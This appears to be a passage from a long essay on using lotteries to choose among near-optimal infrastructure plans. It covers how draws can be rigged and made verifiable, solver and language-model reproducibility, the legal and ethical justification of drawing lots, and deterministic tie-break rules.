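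Kroll and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper, because an honest flip sometimes gives tails. The same applies to any plan with a nonzero chance of being drawn.

The operator can redraw openly if she finds a respectable excuse. Suppose she announces a result, then reports a mistake in the data and redraws once if her preferred plan wasn't chosen. A plan with a 10% chance of selection in each draw then has a 19% chance overall.

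She can also leave the seed alone and reorder the list. A program that draws with unequal odds often converts the seed into a number u between 0 and 1, goes down the list adding up the probabilities, and picks the first plan at which the total exceeds u. In the earlier five-plan example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 gave plans A and D a 20% chance each and plans B and C 30% each. Suppose the seed gives u = 0.62.

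| Order of the list | Plan drawn |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C |
| D, C, B, A | B |
| B, D, A, C | A |
| B, A, D, C | D |

An operator who knows u before she fixes the order can therefore choose any of the four plans without changing their published odds.

Late edits to the list can have the same effect. Suppose a program divides a random number by the number of plans and uses the remainder plus one as the winning position. If the random number is 9,319 and the list has 25 plans, the program picks plan 20. It picks plan 8 if the operator removes a plan, and plan 12 if she adds one. Merging two near-copies may be good practice, but doing it after she knows the random number gives her another draw.

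### A procedure that outsiders can check

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has used a public procedure for choices of this kind for over twenty years. Each year it draws ten voting members of its nominations committee from a pool of volunteers, which numbered around 100 when Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, set out the method. A planner could adapt it as follows:

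1. She gives every plan on the list a permanent number and publishes the list, the probabilities and the code for the draw. She also publishes a hash of these files. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one.
2. She names a public random value that doesn't exist yet, such as the first value from a particular source after noon on 1 December, and states what she will use if that value is late or missing.
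3. When the value appears, she runs the code once.
4. She publishes the value, the result and anything else people need to rerun the draw, and sets a deadline for complaints. Eastlake suggests a window of about a week.

Completing the first two steps before the third prevents the cheating described above. The planner can't search for a favorable seed because she doesn't choose the seed, and she can't rearrange the list because people already have a copy. Anyone can repeat an IETF selection by entering the list and the random values into the *IETF NOMCOM Selection Calculator*, a public web page.

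Eastlake also says that if someone's eligibility is still in dispute when the list comes out, that person stays on it, and nobody changes the numbering afterwards. If the draw picks someone who turns out to be ineligible, the administrator skips that person and takes the next name generated from the same random value. A planner following this approach would draw a full order of plans at the start instead of a single winner. If the first plan fails a later engineering check, the second takes its place without a new draw. She also needs to publish the check before the draw, because otherwise she could reject plans until she reaches one she likes.

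The method has also worked for choosing among technical options. In February 2003, the organization that assigns internet identifiers used it to pick the prefix that marks web addresses written in non-Latin scripts. Many prefixes would have worked, but anyone who knew the choice early could have registered valuable names first.

The 2004 procedure uses the hash function MD5, which is out of date because researchers have since learned to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest planner could prepare two such lists and reveal whichever suited her, so planners should have to use a newer function such as SHA-256.

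### Proving a draw from a confidential list

Sometimes a planner can't publish the list before the draw, for instance because it contains bidders' costs. She can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The commitment reveals nothing about the list, but when she later releases the list and an opening key, anyone can check that she hasn't changed the list.

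An ordinary hash may not hide the contents of a sealed file. If the file contains only a number between one and a million, an outsider can hash all million possibilities and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number, which forms part of the opening key.

The planner can refuse to open the envelope. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then assume the worst about its contents. The planner could also seal several lists and open only the one that gave a good result, so she should lodge a single commitment where everyone can see that it is the only one.

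If the list has to stay secret even after the draw, she can use a zero-knowledge proof, a method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. She commits separately to the code, the inputs and the result, then proves that running the code on the inputs gives the result. Kroll and colleagues recommend this for the visa lottery, where applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied. They note that it is much harder to prove that the secret list contains only real applicants. A planner with a secret list of grids would face the same difficulty, because the proof would not rule out that she had added plans to change the odds.

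Verification can protect the winner as well as the losers. Some people suspect that visa lottery winners secretly helped the US government, and Kroll and colleagues warn that winners could suffer reprisals at home. A construction company whose plan wins a €100 billion lottery could likewise use proof that it didn't bribe anyone.

### Where the random value should come from

The random value must be public, hard to predict and outside the planner's control. Eastlake recommends the winning numbers of government lotteries and advises against share prices and trading volumes, which caused problems when exchanges suspended trading or companies merged. Lottery draws can also fail. Kroll and colleagues mention the 1969 US draft lottery, which was biased towards some birth months, and a lottery employee who installed software on the drawing computer and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

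The value also needs enough possible outcomes. Suppose a planner chooses among 3,000 plans that should be equally likely by dividing a four-digit lottery number by 3,000 and taking the remainder. The first 1,000 plans then get four winning numbers each, and the other 2,000 get three.

Randomness beacons avoid this problem by publishing long random values on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that releases a value about once a minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value has 512 random bits, combines the output of at least two random number generators, and carries a time stamp and a digital signature. A hash links each value to the one before, so NIST could not change an old value without breaking the chain.

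A beacon doesn't help unless the planner specifies beforehand exactly which value she will use. A beacon that publishes every minute gives 1,440 values a day. If she can say afterwards only that she used "Tuesday's value", she has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one that would give her favourite from 263 equally likely plans.

Users of the NIST beacon have to trust NIST not to share values early. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust it because the National Security Agency very likely put a back door into an earlier NIST standard for random numbers. The beacon software drand spreads the trust among organizations, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. Protocol Labs' *Distributed randomness beacon* states that there are more than 20 member organizations and that none of them can manipulate the result alone. If enough members colluded, however,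 they could learn values early.

CURBy, a newer beacon at the University of Colorado, produces random bits from measurements of entangled particles. Help Net Security's *CURBy* quotes a researcher on the project as saying that users can certify where the bits came from. Quantum Computing Report reports that 99.7% of CURBy's attempts succeeded in the first 40 days. Even at that rate, a planner who names one particular value has about a 1 in 300 chance of needing her fallback.

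If a draw mixes several random sources, people need to trust only one of them, provided nobody can choose the last value after seeing the others. Someone with even slight influence over the last source could test which change would give the result they wanted. Eastlake therefore puts the strongest source last, and recommends using at most three or four sources because each extra one may be late or ambiguous. The NIST design has each beacon commit to its random value in advance, so that its operator can't change that value after seeing the others.

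### What an auditor can learn from results

An auditor who sees only the winning plan learns very little about the odds. Suppose a plan with a stated 10% chance wins, and before the draw she thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that the operator had rigged it for that plan. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rigging rises to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

She has more reason to look into it, but it is still ten times as likely that the draw was honest.

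With many draws, she can test the odds directly. If the stated chance is p₀, the true chance is a higher number p₁, and she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the difference, she needs about

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

independent draws.

| Stated chance | True chance | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 100 |
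| 10% | 15% | About 360 |
| 10% | 11% | About 8,000 |

For example, she could report a problem if 100 draws picked the plan 16 or more times. A plan with a 10% chance of being picked in each draw would reach that count about 4% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would reach it about 87% of the time.

A lottery that chooses a plan for the European grid can't be tested by repetition, because nobody will build the grid 100 times. An organization that makes many different draws could still be tested in a similar way. An auditor can add up the stated chances of all the plans from a company suspected of being favoured, and compare the total with the number of times that company won. The auditor should choose the company before looking at the results, since some company will always have been lucky.

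For a single large decision, the auditor has to check the procedure. If the probabilities are in the published files, she can work out each plan's chance from the code. If the code is too complicated for that, she can run it 100,000 times with test seeds, which would estimate a 10% chance to within about 0.2 percentage points. The public random value gives her reason to believe that the real draw followed the code's odds.

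### When the candidate list itself changes

An auditor can easily rerun a draw from a saved list. To check that the planner didn't leave anything out, the auditor may also want to rerun the search that produced the list, which can be much harder.

Solvers for problems with yes-or-no decisions can be erratic. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 benchmark problems, changing only its random seed and the order of the variables and constraints. Many problems gave stable results, but on one, most runs finished in well under a minute while 11 were still running at the four-hour limit. On a previously unsolved problem, only two of the 100 runs proved that they had found the best solution, one in two minutes and the other in almost three hours.

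These runs measured time, effort and the remaining optimality gap, not how often the solver returned a different plan. But if the planner stops at a time limit, a slower run may leave her with a worse plan or none. *Same model, same parameters, but different solutions*, a user's post on the support site of the solver company Gurobi, describes two runs of one model with a 30-minute limit. The first found a plan with an optimality gap of 12.7%, and the second found no plan.

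Much of this variation is avoidable. Gurobi states that its solver gives the same result from the same inputs on the same computer with the same version, even when it uses several processors. Results may change if someone reorders the constraints or rounds a coefficient differently. They may also change if someone sets a time limit, because the computer may be busier on some days than others. The planner can limit the amount of work instead, which stops the solver at exactly the same point each time on the same hardware and settings, according to Gurobi's *WorkLimit*. CPLEX, another solver, has a repeatable parallel mode and a faster one that may differ from run to run, as IBM's *parallel mode switch* explains. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) describes an attempt to make solvers less erratic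 by generating several starting points for the main search and choosing among them or running them side by side.

Language models add another source of variation when they propose the plans, as in Lee and colleagues' system. A model can give different answers to the same prompt even if it always picks the most probable next word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the computer is handling together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from there.

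One study tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With a 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. The models are now old, but newer work finds the same mechanism in larger models.

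*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard remedy, which forces the additions into a fixed order, can cut the number of requests a system handles by up to 74%. Its own method pads each batch to a fixed size. In one test, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the standard remedy and 32.6 with padding. Outputs were identical in the paper's tests, but the guarantee covers only runs with the same hardware, software and number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that reduces differences between number formats for less than 4% extra delay, but it does not guarantee identical outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces repeatable results only for the requests that need them, so a planner could require repeatability when generating official candidates and not during exploratory work.

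The variation also affects the probabilities a model assigns to words, which *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies directly. A planner who uses these probabilities as her base distribution should save them, because the same model may not produce them again.

### How much of this is due to the draw

An unstable search is a problem for every selection rule. If a second run misses the cheapest plan, a rule that always chooses the cheapest plan will also choose a different one. The objection counts against a random draw only to the extent that the draw makes the instability worse.

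A badly designed draw makes the problem much worse. Suppose an auditor reruns the search and a list of 100 equally likely plans loses its last plan, which was neither the winner nor the cheapest.

| Selection rule | Chance that the winner stays the same |
|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 100% |
| Draw by remainder | About 1% |
| Draw by adding up probabilities | About 50% |
| Draw by separate tickets | 100% |

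In the last method, the planner makes a ticket for each plan by hashing the public random value with the plan's permanent label, and the lowest ticket wins. Removing a losing plan doesn't affect the other tickets, and the order of the list no longer matters. For unequal odds, she converts each ticket into a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and picks the plan with the lowest −ln(uᵢ)/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the plan's weight. Each plan then wins with probability wᵢ divided by the total weight.

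Tickets don't remove every difference between runs. The second search may find a new plan that has the lowest ticket. The labels must also be the same in both runs. If a label includes solar capacity to ten decimal places, a rounding difference will give the same plan a new ticket, so the planner might round capacities to the nearest gigawatt. With a quantilizer, a change in the list of plans can also move the cut-off and alter the weights.

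A public draw is in one respect easier to defend than a fixed rule. If a search can give different results each time, a planner who always builds the cheapest plan can run it ten times, see which plan wins each time and publish the run she prefers. If a random value drawn after publication selects the plan, she can still publish the run that gives her favourite the best odds, but she can't choose the winner. Under either rule, she can reduce this freedom by fixing the search settings in advance and taking the solver's seed from a randomness beacon.

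### What the checks cost

Careful engineering fully answers the complaint that nobody can rerun a draw, and saving the list and seed costs almost nothing. Showing that the planner drew only once takes up more time and flexibility than money. She has to wait for the random value and then for complaints, and if someone finds a better plan after she freezes the list, she must leave it out or start again in public. Making the search repeatable is the most expensive part, because she may need slower solver settings, more computing for language models, and an archive of the original software, and perhaps the hardware, for as long as anyone might challenge the decision.

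These checks establish the odds only for plans on the published list. A random value can't show whether the list and its weights were fair, because that depends on who set them.

Draws are easier to audit when the choice recurs every day. An electricity market could announce once that it will break ties with the first beacon value after bidding closes, and publish a commitment to each day's offers before that value appears. It would have to run the schedule immediately and hear complaints later, but anyone could repeat the calculation once the offers became public, which would help if the market's rules require repeatable results. After a year, an auditor would also have enough draws to tell a 10% chance from a 15% one. An auditor can't check the odds this way for a power line that a planner chooses once, so any gap in the published procedure matters more.

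## Justifying a draw to the people it affects

A planner can prove that a draw was honest and still not satisfy the people who lose. Suppose a new power line could follow either of two valleys, and the draw picks the western one. People there will ask why she chose their valley. If her rule were to build the cheapest line, she could answer that the western route costs €4 million less. After a draw, she can say only that both routes were eligible and that each had its stated chance.

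Philosophers call "why this and not that?" a contrastive question, because a good answer has to name a difference between the two options. "Both routes met the safety standard" doesn't name one. A draw still allows contrastive answers about plans that were excluded from it. If a third route cost more than the slack allowed, its supporters know why it lost. Only people asking about two plans within the slack are left with the answer that both qualified.

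In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2017) distinguishes first-order reasons, which favour one option over the others, from second-order reasons, which support choosing some option even if nothing favours any particular one. "The region needs a line by 2030, and either valley would do" is a second-order reason. A planner who draws lots relies on reasons like this, but she also needs a reason for using chance instead of her own preference.

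### When "both were eligible" is enough

Whether people should accept her answer depends on what they can say in reply.

| Reply from the western valley | Does the planner have an answer? |
|---|---|
| "The two routes are equal in every way you measured" | Yes, if she had looked hard enough for differences |
| "The eastern route was €1 million cheaper" | Only if she had decided beforehand that €1 million was too little to settle the matter |
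| "The eastern route was €400 million cheaper" | Only if she has a strong reason to set the cost estimates aside, such as distrust of the score |
| "You never counted the school beside our route" | No, she needs to correct the comparison |

When two routes tie exactly, whichever valley loses could make the same complaint. Vermeule proposes a similar test for judges, which he calls mirror-image reversibility. If a critic could attack the opposite choice on exactly the same ground, any choice may have been arbitrary. Two routes whose costs differ by 2% fail this test because only the more expensive one can be criticized for wasting money. A uniform draw with a slack of 5% will therefore usually fail it, unless the planner can defend ignoring gaps of that size.

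A fixed rule doesn't always give people a better explanation than a draw does. If the rule's last step is to take the lowest plan number, the planner can name a difference between the routes, but that difference is no reason to prefer either. Adam Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, calls such rules "orthogonally random" because they have nothing to do with any sound basis for the decision. One of his examples is police on the New York subway searching every nth passenger's bag. Telling people "yours was plan 12" is about as satisfying to them as "your number came up", and they may also wonder who numbered the plans.

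### Keeping bad reasons out

Much of the philosophical case for drawing lots concerns choices that someone must make without a good reason to prefer one option. Jon Elster, a social theorist whose work Samaha draws on, argued that honesty requires people to admit how often they are uncertain. He defended drawing lots in some custody disputes, where nobody can tell which parent would be better and a long fight would probably hurt the child.

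Samaha writes that when judges can't use lots, some may convince themselves that they know more than they do, and others may avoid thinking hard about a difficult question in case they find that it has no answer. They may also accept privately that the case is a tie but write an opinion claiming that the law allowed only one result. Personal bias can then decide the case. A planner might likewise learn which valley votes for the governing party and then convince herself that the other valley's scenery is less valuable. If she has already committed to a draw, that judgment can't affect the choice.

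A silly fixed rule such as "oldest people win" would also tie an official's hands and cost little to run, as Samaha points out. Unlike that rule, a lottery gives everyone in the pool an equal chance.

### Equal claims and unequal ones

Two philosophers have explained why an equal chance might be worth having. According to Samaha, Peter Stone defends the lottery as an impartial way to distribute something when competing claims to it are equally strong. John Broome regards the lottery as a kind of substitute satisfaction. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, the one who doesn't get it has at least had a chance.

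Both arguments apply only when different people gain or lose under different plans. If two plans both route the line through the western valley and differ only in the make of cable, choosing between them by a draw is no fairer to anyone.

Even then, the claims have to be equal. A valley that already has two power lines may have a stronger claim to be spared a third, which equal odds would ignore. The planner could use unequal odds instead. Samaha mentions the Georgia land lottery of 1832, which gave veterans, orphans and some others double the usual chance of winning land acquired from Native Americans. The lottery also shows that fair odds achieve little when the pool leaves out people with a claim, since no odds among the entrants could do justice to the people who had lost the land.

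The argument also weakens if people can share the benefit or burden. Samaha gives the example of the ball from Barry Bonds's record-breaking home run. A California judge found two men's claims to it equally good, so he ordered it sold and the proceeds split equally. A power line can't run through half of each valley, but if the valley without the line helps pay to compensate the other, there is less unfairness for the draw to make up for.

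### The duty to judge

Opponents argue that an official who draws lots has stopped doing her job. In 1811, a Pennsylvania judge wrote that every honest man must condemn the decision of a contested case by chance. Samaha, who is sympathetic to lotteries, partly agrees, because a draw distances the official from the result and so weakens her accountability and her reasons to make an effort. People can dispute her decision to hold a draw, but not the number that comes up.

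Defenders of a draw can reply that the planner has already used her judgement to decide which plans are eligible and what odds they get. Neil Duxbury argues in *Random Justice* that when reasoning would take too long and its conclusions would be strongly contestable, drawing lots may well be the most economical and impartial way to decide. He considers people's dislike of the idea understandable but not necessarily rational. He adds that lawyers generally value reason above rationality in this sense. A planner has to deal with officials and courts as they are, including any that share this preference.

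The worry about effort seems to me harder to dismiss than the worry about honour. Under a rule that always builds the cheapest plan, an engineer who finds a saving of €3 million may change which line is built. If twenty routes are in a draw, the same saving matters only when it moves a route across the eligibility limit, so her staff will have less reason to look for it.

### How courts treat decisions by lot

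American judges punish one another for deciding cases by chance. In 2003, Michigan's highest court censured Helen Brown, a family court judge, over a coin toss. A father and the children's grandparents couldn't agree on who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Brown urged them to settle it themselves, found their arguments equally compelling, and ordered the toss. Samaha considers her choice perfectly rational. Brown also faced a second, unrelated misconduct charge. In New York, a disciplinary commission barred a judge from office after he tossed a coin to decide whether to sentence a defendant to 20 or 30 days in jail.

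The same courts are much more tolerant of lotteries that other officials run. Samaha could hardly find a case in which a court struck down an official decision for being deliberately random. In *Schenck v. City of Hudson* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld a city's lottery for permits to build homes. The city had capped the number of developments each year and reserved most of the places for priority projects, such as affordable housing. The court reasoned that a lottery would save administrative costs and avoid uncomfortably subjective decisions. In Minnesota, a court let Minneapolis randomly choose which 800 of more than 2,000 valid applicants to test for 20 firefighting jobs.

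Judges sometimes suggest a lottery themselves. In 1968, applicants for public housing in New York complained that the city had no recognizable method of choosing among them. A federal appeals court proposed that the city choose among equally qualified applicants by lot or by date of application.

These rulings give a grid planner only limited support, because the officials were sharing out permits, jobs and homes among people who wanted them, not choosing a public policy by lot. The closest parallel may be an old practice in property law. When joint owners of land separate, courts in some states divide it into plots as nearly equal in value as they can and assign the plots by lot. The owners can trade plots afterwards, but people living in a valley can't trade away a power line built there.

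Federal agencies face a further obstacle, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts take this to mean that an agency must give reasons connecting the facts it found to its choice. In *Judulang v. Holder*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Supreme Court would reverse an immigration policy "in an instant" if the agency had set it by flipping a coin. No one had flipped a coin in that case, and Vermeule reads the remark narrowly because the agency's actual criteria had no real connection to the purposes of immigration law. He defends coin tosses only for officials who have pursued the law's purposes as far as the evidence allows.

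Vermeule's best example is the flat-tailed horned lizard. The Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether to list it as a threatened species, but scientists had discredited the old way of counting lizards and the new way wasn't ready. The Secretary found that the lizards were surviving in most of their range, and a court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule objects that the opposite finding would have had no better support. He thinks courts should accept a decision in such cases, even one made by coin toss, because demanding further reasons only forces officials to invent them. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule 2016) extends the point to agencies short of time, information or money.

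Vermeule is arguing about what the law should be. He acknowledges that courts are hostile to randomization and that agencies never openly use it to choose between options. His argument also fits a grid planner less well than it fits the lizard case. Nobody had any idea how many lizards there were, but the planner has a cost estimate for every plan, and a court could ask why she didn't use it.

Swiss law is more open to drawing lots. In 2011, the Federal Supreme Court set conditions under which officials may decide by lot. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the procedure must be transparent and credible, and all contestants must compete on equal terms. Officials may draw the lots physically or electronically.

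### Evidence from research funders

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) is a good place to look for evidence of how people respond to these draws. Its grant budget often runs out partway through a group of good proposals. Heyard (2021) reports that reviewers agree poorly with one another, especially about proposals near the funding line, which is one reason to distrust small differences in their scores.

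SNSF tried lotteries in one fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and then allowed them in all its schemes. Panel members separately rate each proposal from 1 to 9, and a statistical model ranks the proposals, allowing for chance variation in the ratings. If the funding line runs through a group of proposals of equal quality, the committee may hold a draw or, according to SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, fund none of that group. For a draw, staff put numbered slips into opaque capsules, and someone is filmed taking the capsules one at a time from a clear bowl.

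The groups of proposals that SNSF decides by lot are small. In March 2021, when SNSF first used lots in its main project funding for mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals, or about 3%. A uniform draw among hundreds of near-optimal grid plans leaves far more to chance.

SNSF tells applicants in their decision letters if a draw settled the outcome and, reporting on its own scheme, says that people in the pilot generally accepted this. The most recent independent evidence comes from CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024). The three consultancies surveyed 2,004 applicants, 175 panel members and 996 outside reviewers, interviewed 27 people, and analysed 3,137 proposals. Panel members worried that scores were bunching near the top of the scale and sending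 too many proposals into the draw. The consultancies found from the data that this fear was largely unfounded, and advised SNSF to explain the ranking and the draw better.

The survey is limited evidence of acceptance because at most a quarter of each group responded, and the questions covered a whole package of reforms, including a new CV format. Members of SNSF's own Research Council were more sceptical about the package than other groups. Still, the complaint about the number of draws suggests that people may object to a lottery partly because they overestimate how much it decides. A planner can correct that overestimate by publishing the figure.

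The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, has used lots to award a small number of grants since 2017. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that researchers monitored the foundation's trial and found that partly random selection after scientific review made the group of people funded more diverse. This is a benefit of the draw, but it doesn't show that the people who lost thought it was fair.

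Scientists' acceptance of a draw may also not extend to people living beside a power line. A rejected scientist can usually apply again elsewhere, and SNSF at least tells her in its letter that her proposal was very good. The equivalent message to the western valley, that an equally good plan would have spared it, is honest but may well make people angrier.

### Honest indifference or too little effort

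If the planner has no reason to prefer either route, a draw is more honest than a justification she makes up afterwards. It also lets people challenge her claim that the routes were equal, rather than rebut an invented reason that never affected the decision.

But "we found no difference" may mean only that nobody looked very hard. Suppose two routes have the same estimated cost, and the true difference D between them follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A study that revealed D would let the planner pick the cheaper route. Compared with a coin toss, it would save on average

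E|D|/2 = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

If σ is €50 million, the study is worth about €20 million. Even a rough study that explains only a tenth of the variance in D is worth about €6.3 million. If that study costs €200,000 and takes a month, she should do it before holding a draw. Choosing by plan number without the study would waste the same money, so the mistake is stopping too early. But a draw makes it easier to stop too early because it looks like a respectable way to finish.

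Courts have dealt with this problem in environmental cases. When the US National Park Service wanted to let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska, a court required it to study the effects in full. Vermeule agrees with that result because the Park Service's own records showed that cheap studies could have dispelled much of the uncertainty. He disagrees with a ruling about Yellowstone's grizzly bears, in which judges demanded to know why the responsible agency hadn't done more research before removing the bears' protection. Officials sometimes have to stop researching even though nobody can estimate what another study would be worth.

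He also considers the risk that officials will claim uncertainty to hide favouritism, and replies that they can lie about any kind of decision. That's true, but a planner can reduce the risk by listing the differences she looked for, the resources each check took and what she found.

### What the planner should tell people

An explanation that people can examine needs to say how she decided which plans were eligible, why she set the remaining differences aside, who fixed the odds, and what happens to those who lose. For the two valleys, it might read:

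> We compared 41 routes. Six met every safety and environmental standard and cost within €3 million of the cheapest. Before we had any cost estimates, the regional council decided that it valued an equal chance for each valley more than a saving of €3 million. Four of the six routes cross the western valley and two cross the eastern, so the council gave each western route a chance of 1 in 8 and each eastern route 1 in 4. The draw picked a western route. The cheapest route, which crosses the eastern valley, would have cost €2 million less. Households near the line will receive compensation under the published scale. Anyone may challenge the list of routes or the facts behind it until 15 January. We will not repeat the draw just because people dislike the result.

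The council justifies ignoring €3 million with a value judgement, which voters can dispute. "Our estimates aren't accurate enough to tell" would have been a weaker reason, because even a noisy estimate is a reason to choose the cheaper route. The council also admits in the notice that the cheapest route lost. If it had hidden this, opponents would probably have found out anyway, and they would have had good reason to distrust the rest of the notice.

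An elected council set the odds, so people who think each route should have had an equal chance know whom to blame, and they would have a serious argument. Equal odds for each route would have given the western valley a two in three chance of getting the line. The council instead gave each valley equal odds, which lowered the western valley's chance to one in two at the eastern valley's expense. That may be hard to defend if far more people live in one valley than in the other.

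People who lose a draw need a way to get mistakes corrected. The SNSF gives rejected applicants the main grounds for its decision and lets them ask for reconsideration or appeal to a court within 30 days. A planner should likewise hear complaints about eligibility, and should state the remedy before the draw. If the winning route should never have been on the list, the drawn order already determines which route replaces it. If the planner wrongly left out a route that already had a label, she can calculate its ticket and see whether it would have won.

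## Writing a deterministic tie-break and knowing when to prefer it

A planner can explain her choice to people in the losing valley more easily if a real difference between the routes decided it. A deterministic tie-break can base the choice on such a difference, provided she writes down which differences count, and in what order, before she knows which plan they favour. The simplest tie-break is to always build the cheapest plan. A fuller one treats plans that cost almost the same as equal on cost, then chooses between them by other things people care about.

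### Writing the rule

The planner first sets the slack. Because noise alone is no reason to ignore a cost gap, she needs to decide how much she would truly pay for a plan that does better on other criteria. Call that amount δ. Measured gaps between plans tend to overstate the true gaps, so model error tells her how large a measured gap corresponds to δ. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true cost differences between plans, and σ the standard deviation of the errors in those differences. If both follow normal distributions centred on zero, a measured gap g has an expected true value of

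g · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

and the slack that corresponds to δ is

ε = δ (τ² + σ²)/τ²

If she would give up 1%, and τ and σ are both 1.6%, the slack is 2%. She can find σ by running the plans through the same scenarios, and τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured differences.

This formula allows more slack when the model is less accurate. If σ were 4.8%, the slack would be 10%, so a team with careless estimates would have more freedom to choose. Someone outside the team should therefore measure the error, and the planner should set a ceiling on the slack in advance.

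She should then compare every plan's cost with that of the cheapest plan, rather than comparing plans in pairs. Suppose three routes called Hill, Lake and Moor cost €100 million, €101.5 million and €103 million, and would disturb 300, 200 and 100 households. A committee compares two routes at a time, preferring the one that disturbs fewer households if their costs are within 2% of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise. Lake then beats Hill, Moor beats Lake, and Hill beats Moor. If the committee compares two routes and sets the winner against the third, the third route always wins, so whoever writes the agenda can choose the route. If the committee instead compares every cost with Hill's, Moor drops out because it costs 3% more, and Lake wins in any order because it disturbs fewer households than Hill.

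Pairwise comparison can also let costs rise gradually. If a planner revises a plan every year and accepts any new version that costs up to 1.5% more than the last, the plan could cost 16% more after ten years.

Once she has the near-optimal set, she applies her other criteria in order. Each needs a tolerance, since a route shouldn't win merely because it spares one extra household. Call the near-optimal set S₀. Let f_k(x) be plan x's result on criterion k, with lower numbers better, and let t_k be the tolerance. The plans that survive criterion k are

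S_k = { x in S_{k−1} : f_k(x) ≤ (the lowest f_k in S_{k−1}) + t_k }

Applying a criterion never eliminates the best remaining plan on that criterion, so the planner always has at least one plan left. If several remain at the end, she picks one using a rule unrelated to their merits.

In a linear model the near-optimal set is infinite, so she can't compare its plans one by one. Instead, she can cap the cost and have the solver minimize each criterion in turn. As the final rule, she can choose the plan with the smallest sum of squared differences from a reference plan, because a convex set contains exactly one such plan.

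### Choosing the secondary criteria

Cost in the worst scenario is a good criterion if some plans are cheap on average but ruinous in, say, a year with little wind. But a single scenario can then determine which plan is chosen, so anyone who can add an extreme scenario can influence the choice. To reduce this risk, the planner can fix the scenarios before she sees the plans, or use each plan's average cost across its worst tenth of scenarios.

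She can measure a plan's reversibility by how much money she would lose if she cancelled it after two years. This criterion should rank high when she distrusts the score but can't name the error. It makes a flaw in the chosen plan cheaper to correct, though it doesn't make a flawed plan less likely to win, as a random draw sometimes does. It can also reward delay, because a plan that builds nothing for two years looks perfectly reversible.

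Breaking ties in favour of the plan closest to the current one protects people who have already bought land or hired workers because of the current plan. It also stops a trivial data revision from replacing one plan with a completely different one. However, it makes old mistakes more likely to persist, and whoever drew up the original plan keeps some influence over every later one.

A planner who wants to harm fewer people has to define harm. Counting the households near a power line treats a spoiled view and a demolished home alike, so she may want to compare plans by their severe harms first and then by their milder ones. Counting people also tends to send power lines through thinly populated places again and again.

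### Five routes and two orderings

Suppose five routes for a power line cost between €500 million and €510 million, so all are within 2% of the cheapest.

| Route | Cost (€ million) | Cost in the worst scenario (€ million) | Households within 200 metres | Unrecoverable after two years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 500.0 | 640 | 310 | 90 |
| Ridge | 503.0 | 585 | 240 | 120 |
| River | 505.0 | 590 | 180 | 60 |
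| Plain | 508.0 | 625 | 170 | 40 |
| North | 509.8 | 610 | 95 | 70 |

The tolerances are €10 million for the worst scenario, ten households, and zero for unrecoverable money.

If worst-scenario cost comes first, Ridge is lowest at €585 million, and only River is within €10 million of it. Households come next, and River wins because it affects 60 fewer than Ridge. With the same facts and tolerances but households first, North wins immediately because it affects 95 households and no other route comes within ten of that.

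Now suppose households come first and a revised quote raises North's cost by €300,000 to €510.1 million, which is over the limit. Plain and River have the fewest households among the remaining routes and are within ten of each other. River does better in the worst scenario, so it wins. A cost increase of 0.06% has nearly doubled the number of households beside the line. The same thing happens if North's cost stays the same and Coast, which would not have won anyway, becomes €300,000 cheaper. The limit then falls to just under €509.7 million, and North is again too expensive.

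A uniform draw has a milder version of this problem. When North crosses the limit, its chance falls from 20% to zero, and every other route's chance rises to 25%.

The jump occurs because the rule ignores cost differences below the limit and rejects any route above it. North originally cost €4.8 million more than River and spared 85 households, or about €56,000 per household. The new quote raises that to €60,000, which may not be much harder to justify. If the council can agree on a value for sparing a household, it can add that amount to each route's cost for every household affected and choose the route with the lowest total. At North's original cost, River wins if the value is €50,000 and North wins if it is €60,000. A small change can still switch the choice, but only when the totals are almost equal, so the council loses little by its own standards.

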